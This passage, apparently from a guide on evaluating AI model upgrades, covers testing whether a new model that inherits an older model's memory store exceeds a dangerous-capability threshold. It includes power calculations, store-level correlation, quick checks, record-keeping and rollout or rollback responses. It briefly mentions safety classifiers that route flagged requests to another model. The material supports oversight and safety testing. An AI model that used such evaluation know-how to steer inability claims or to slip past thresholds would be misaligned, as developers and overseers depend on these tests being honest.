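| Frozen library, original tasks | The final skills | Whether skills help when a task recurs |
| Frozen library, new tasks | The final skills | Whether skills help with related work |

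Scores on the original tasks and on new tasks can move in opposite directions. With skills based on its own attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 48.9% of the original tasks, compared with 38.9% without skills. On the new tasks, it completed 32.2% with skills and 37.8% without. Each figure covers 90 tasks, so the drop is only five tasks and could be chance, but a tester who had repeated only the original tasks would have seen a clear success.

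Across ten models, agents completed an average of 37.6% of the new tasks with the raw records and about 34.7% with nothing. Skills that a model updated after every attempt added less than half a point. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning records into skills often loses useful details. A test of an upgrade that uses only A's notes could therefore understate what B can do in a product that also keeps the original conversations. The benchmark doesn't measure inheritance, because these models used skills from their own work, but its controls would work just as well with an inherited library.

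A tester should also check that the test can detect the effects it is meant to measure. Before their main runs, Goyal and Ray confirmed that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and dropped further as they corrupted the store. These checks exposed four bugs, including one that cut off answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the opposite check, comparing two samples from the same model, where finding a difference would mean the test is faulty.

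### How many tasks and stores?

In the example, the tester wants to be able to tell 40% from 52%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent tasks needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.52, n is about 267. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of the formula, and the free Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation.

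But tasks that use the same store aren't independent. If one store contains a very useful note, B may do well on many of that store's tasks, so 20 tasks from one store provide less information than 20 tasks from 20 stores. With m tasks per store and a correlation ρ between their results, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 tasks per store and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the tester needs about 774 tasks from 39 stores instead of 267 tasks.

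Using fewer tasks from each store reduces the number of runs but requires more stores. The table assumes the same correlation of 0.1.

| Tasks per store | Tasks per condition | Stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 267 | 267 |
| 5 | 374 | 75 |
| 20 | 774 | 39 |
| 50 | 1,575 | 32 |

The tester would need at least 27 stores, even with unlimited tasks from each one.

The 0.1 is only an assumption, and the true correlation could be much higher. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each coding task 13 times and needed to multiply its sample by between 2.4 and 12.4, which implies correlations of about 0.12 to 0.95. Repeated runs of the same task should be more alike than different tasks with the same store. Still, at a correlation of 0.3 the tester would need about 1,790 tasks from 90 stores. A small pilot should measure the correlation first.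 It can also reveal faults in the test itself. Goyal and Ray first calculated that they needed 248 histories, because their notes were preserving only 46% of the evidence. After they fixed the notes, they needed only 48.

**Pairing** can reduce the number of tasks needed. B attempts the same tasks with and without the store, and the tester analyses the difference on each task. A task that is hard for B without the store will usually be fairly hard with it too, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls by half, to about 134 independent tasks. With 20 tasks per store, and differences that again have a correlation of 0.1 within a store, the requirement rises to about 387 tasks from 20 stores.

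In practice the saving may be larger. Tablan and colleagues' published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.77 between Sonnet's results with Mistral's notes and its results without memory, so pairing reduced the variance by about three quarters. They averaged four attempts per task, which removes some of the luck and raises the correlation. Miller also recommends repeated attempts, but they don't count as extra tasks. Tablan and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together. When several tasks share a store, a tester should resample whole stores.

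Small differences would still take too many tasks to detect. Detecting the three-point drop that the old instructions caused in B's score would take about 4,300 independent tasks per condition without pairing. Showing that B's 12-point gain from the store is smaller than A's 13-point gain would take more than 70,000, so that one-point difference doesn't support any conclusion.

For an inability claim, the tester also has to check the upper end of the error range. With 267 independent tasks, B's cold-start score of 40% has a 95% interval of about 34% to 46%, entirely below the 50% threshold. Its score of 52% with the inherited store has an interval of about 46% to 58%. This result doesn't prove that B's true rate is over 50%, but it can't support the developer's claim that it isn't. With this many tasks, any score above about 44% would leave the claim unsupported.

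### One store is only one possible history

If A had done its tasks in a different order or had different luck, it would have written different notes. Running more tasks on one store measures that store more precisely, but it doesn't show what results a different store would have produced.

*PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, gives an idea of how much the gain from memory varies between runs. In three separate runs of one agent, building up memory raised its score by an average of 13 points, with a standard deviation of 4. For a second version of the agent, the average gain was 15 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Three runs are too few to estimate these figures precisely. But if B's gain of 12 points also had a standard deviation of 4, B could easily score 48%, below the threshold, with another store that A wrote on the same tasks.

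Some of this variation must come from luck in the original attempts. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that an agent without memory solved 65.4% of 812 web tasks at least once in three tries, but only 43.3% in all three. A task that succeeds in one run and fails in the next will lead to different notes, which may affect later tasks.

Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't cover variation between runs. They expect it to be small in their experiment because notes about other tasks seemed to make little difference to an agent's first attempt at a new one. In a coding project, where one lesson can apply to many tasks, the variation could be much larger.

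The tester should have the earlier model, A, build several stores from the same tasks in different orders, and report the spread of results as well as the average. A claim that the new model can't do a task should rest on its results with the most helpful store, not on the average, because some customer may have a store like it. If the tester uses copies of real users' stores instead, each user has only one history, so the tester has to rely on having enough users.

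### A quick check with 20 questions

A full test is expensive, so most teams won't repeat it for every change. Goyal and Ray tried to predict each store's score on 140 questions from its score on 20 others. The correlation was 0.86, but the average error was about ten percentage points.

Chance alone would cause most of that error. If a model's true score is 50%, a random set of 20 questions will miss it by about nine points on average. The check was less accurate for a memory format it hadn't been calibrated on, where it overestimated scores by about three points. It also tended to pull very high and very low scores towards the middle.

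Goyal and Ray recommend using the check to rank possible upgrades or stop an obviously bad one, and running the full test before approving any upgrade. If B normally answers 60% of questions about a project but only 20% with the inherited notes, 20 questions are enough to justify stopping the upgrade. That is too few to distinguish the example's 52% from 48%. Because the check measures recall, a good result doesn't show that a store is safe.

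### Keep records that others can check

Goyal and Ray's record-keeping rules suit this kind of test well, since a small mistake about which model read which store could reverse the result. Their main rules are:

- Before a run, save the versions of the code, model and tokenizer (the software that splits text into pieces for the model), along with the settings and random seeds.
- Before calling a model, check that the server is running the intended one, with the right context limit and embedding model. Stop the run if it isn't.
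- Give every repeated attempt its own cache. An early version of their software reused saved answers, so the repeats weren't independent.
- Save the raw responses, and calculate the statistics with a separate program.
- If a model reaches its output limit, count that as a failure instead of dropping the attempt.
- Log every change to the plan, and keep the original data when correcting an analysis.

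They also recorded their planned tests in a digitally signed file before collecting the main results. This is especially useful with six conditions, which allow 15 pairwise comparisons, because a team that wanted a reassuring answer could probably find one among them. If a team wants to look at all 15, *evalci* can adjust the results for the number of comparisons.

The check on the server matters for models with automatic fallbacks. For example, Fable 5's biology classifiers send flagged requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In Claude's own apps and Claude Code, this switching is on by default for Fable 5 and 5.1. If users turn it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. A tester who wants Fable's own score should turn off switching and record the refusals.

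### What to do with the result

The team should choose its responses before it sees the scores. A reasonable set would be:

| Result with the inherited store | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Below the danger threshold even at the top of the error range, with no new safety failures | Release the model with the store |
| Safe, but clearly worse than with the model's own store | Release, and rebuild the store from the original records |
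| Unsafe actions that trace back to particular items | Quarantine those items and test again |
| Worse than a cold start, with no clear cause | Reset the store, after saving a copy |
| At or above the danger threshold, or too close to tell | Don't release on a claim of inability |

In the example, B falls in the last row. The developer could still release B if it has safeguards that work with the store in place, or it could keep A for the affected customers. Resetting everyone's store wouldn't make the inability claim valid again. B would return to 40% at first, but it would then write its own notes and could reach 60%. Customers could also reload their old skill files.

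**Rebuilding** a store is mainly worthwhile if the original records still exist, because B can't restore facts that A never wrote down. Rebuilding also makes the model more capable, so a team should never do it to fix a result that is too close to a danger threshold.

To **quarantine** an item, the team moves it somewhere the agent can't read it but an investigator still can. The team then searches for copies and repeats the tasks that went wrong. Managed Agents has a process called dreaming that consolidates a store into a new one and leaves the original unchanged, so the team can test the new store before switching to it.

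A **reset** is a last resort because users lose help they may have spent years building up. The team should first save a copy outside the product. In Managed Agents, for example, archiving a store is irreversible and prevents new sessions from using it.

Even a good result justifies only a staged rollout at first, because a test with several hundred tasks will miss rare failures. A team needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks. B can start with a small share of accounts while the rest stay on A. The team should decide beforehand which failures would stop the rollout. The first accounts should include some with old, large stores, since new accounts would show little about inheritance.

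### When old and new models share a store

During a staged rollout, A and B may work on the same project, and Managed Agents lets several agents write to one store at the same time. Fable 5 may also read notes that Opus 5 wrote, if a fallback hands a conversation from Fable to Opus and the product later saves a memory of it. In either case, the team has to test A with B's notes as well as B with A's, because a store can help one model and hurt the other.

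Rolling back creates the same problem if it restores the old model without the old store. Suppose the ferry company's vendor finds a fault in B after three weeks and restores A. A now reads three weeks of B's notes, which nobody has tested it with. B may have deleted a reminder that only A needed, such as the line telling it to run all the tests.

The simplest precaution is to keep the two models' notes in separate stores. When a store has outgrown its purpose, Anthropic suggests making it read-only and attaching a new one for new content. A team could do this at every upgrade. B would read A's notes but write only to its own store, and after a rollback the team could detach B's store. But B couldn't correct A's mistakes, so the note about the refund test would stay until a person removed it.

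If both models write to one store, the team needs a complete copy of it from just before the upgrade. Managed Agents keeps old versions of each memory for 30 days, and the most recent versions for longer, but it has no restore command, so the team has to retrieve each old version and write it back. A team that might roll back after more than 30 days should export its own copy before the new model writes anything.
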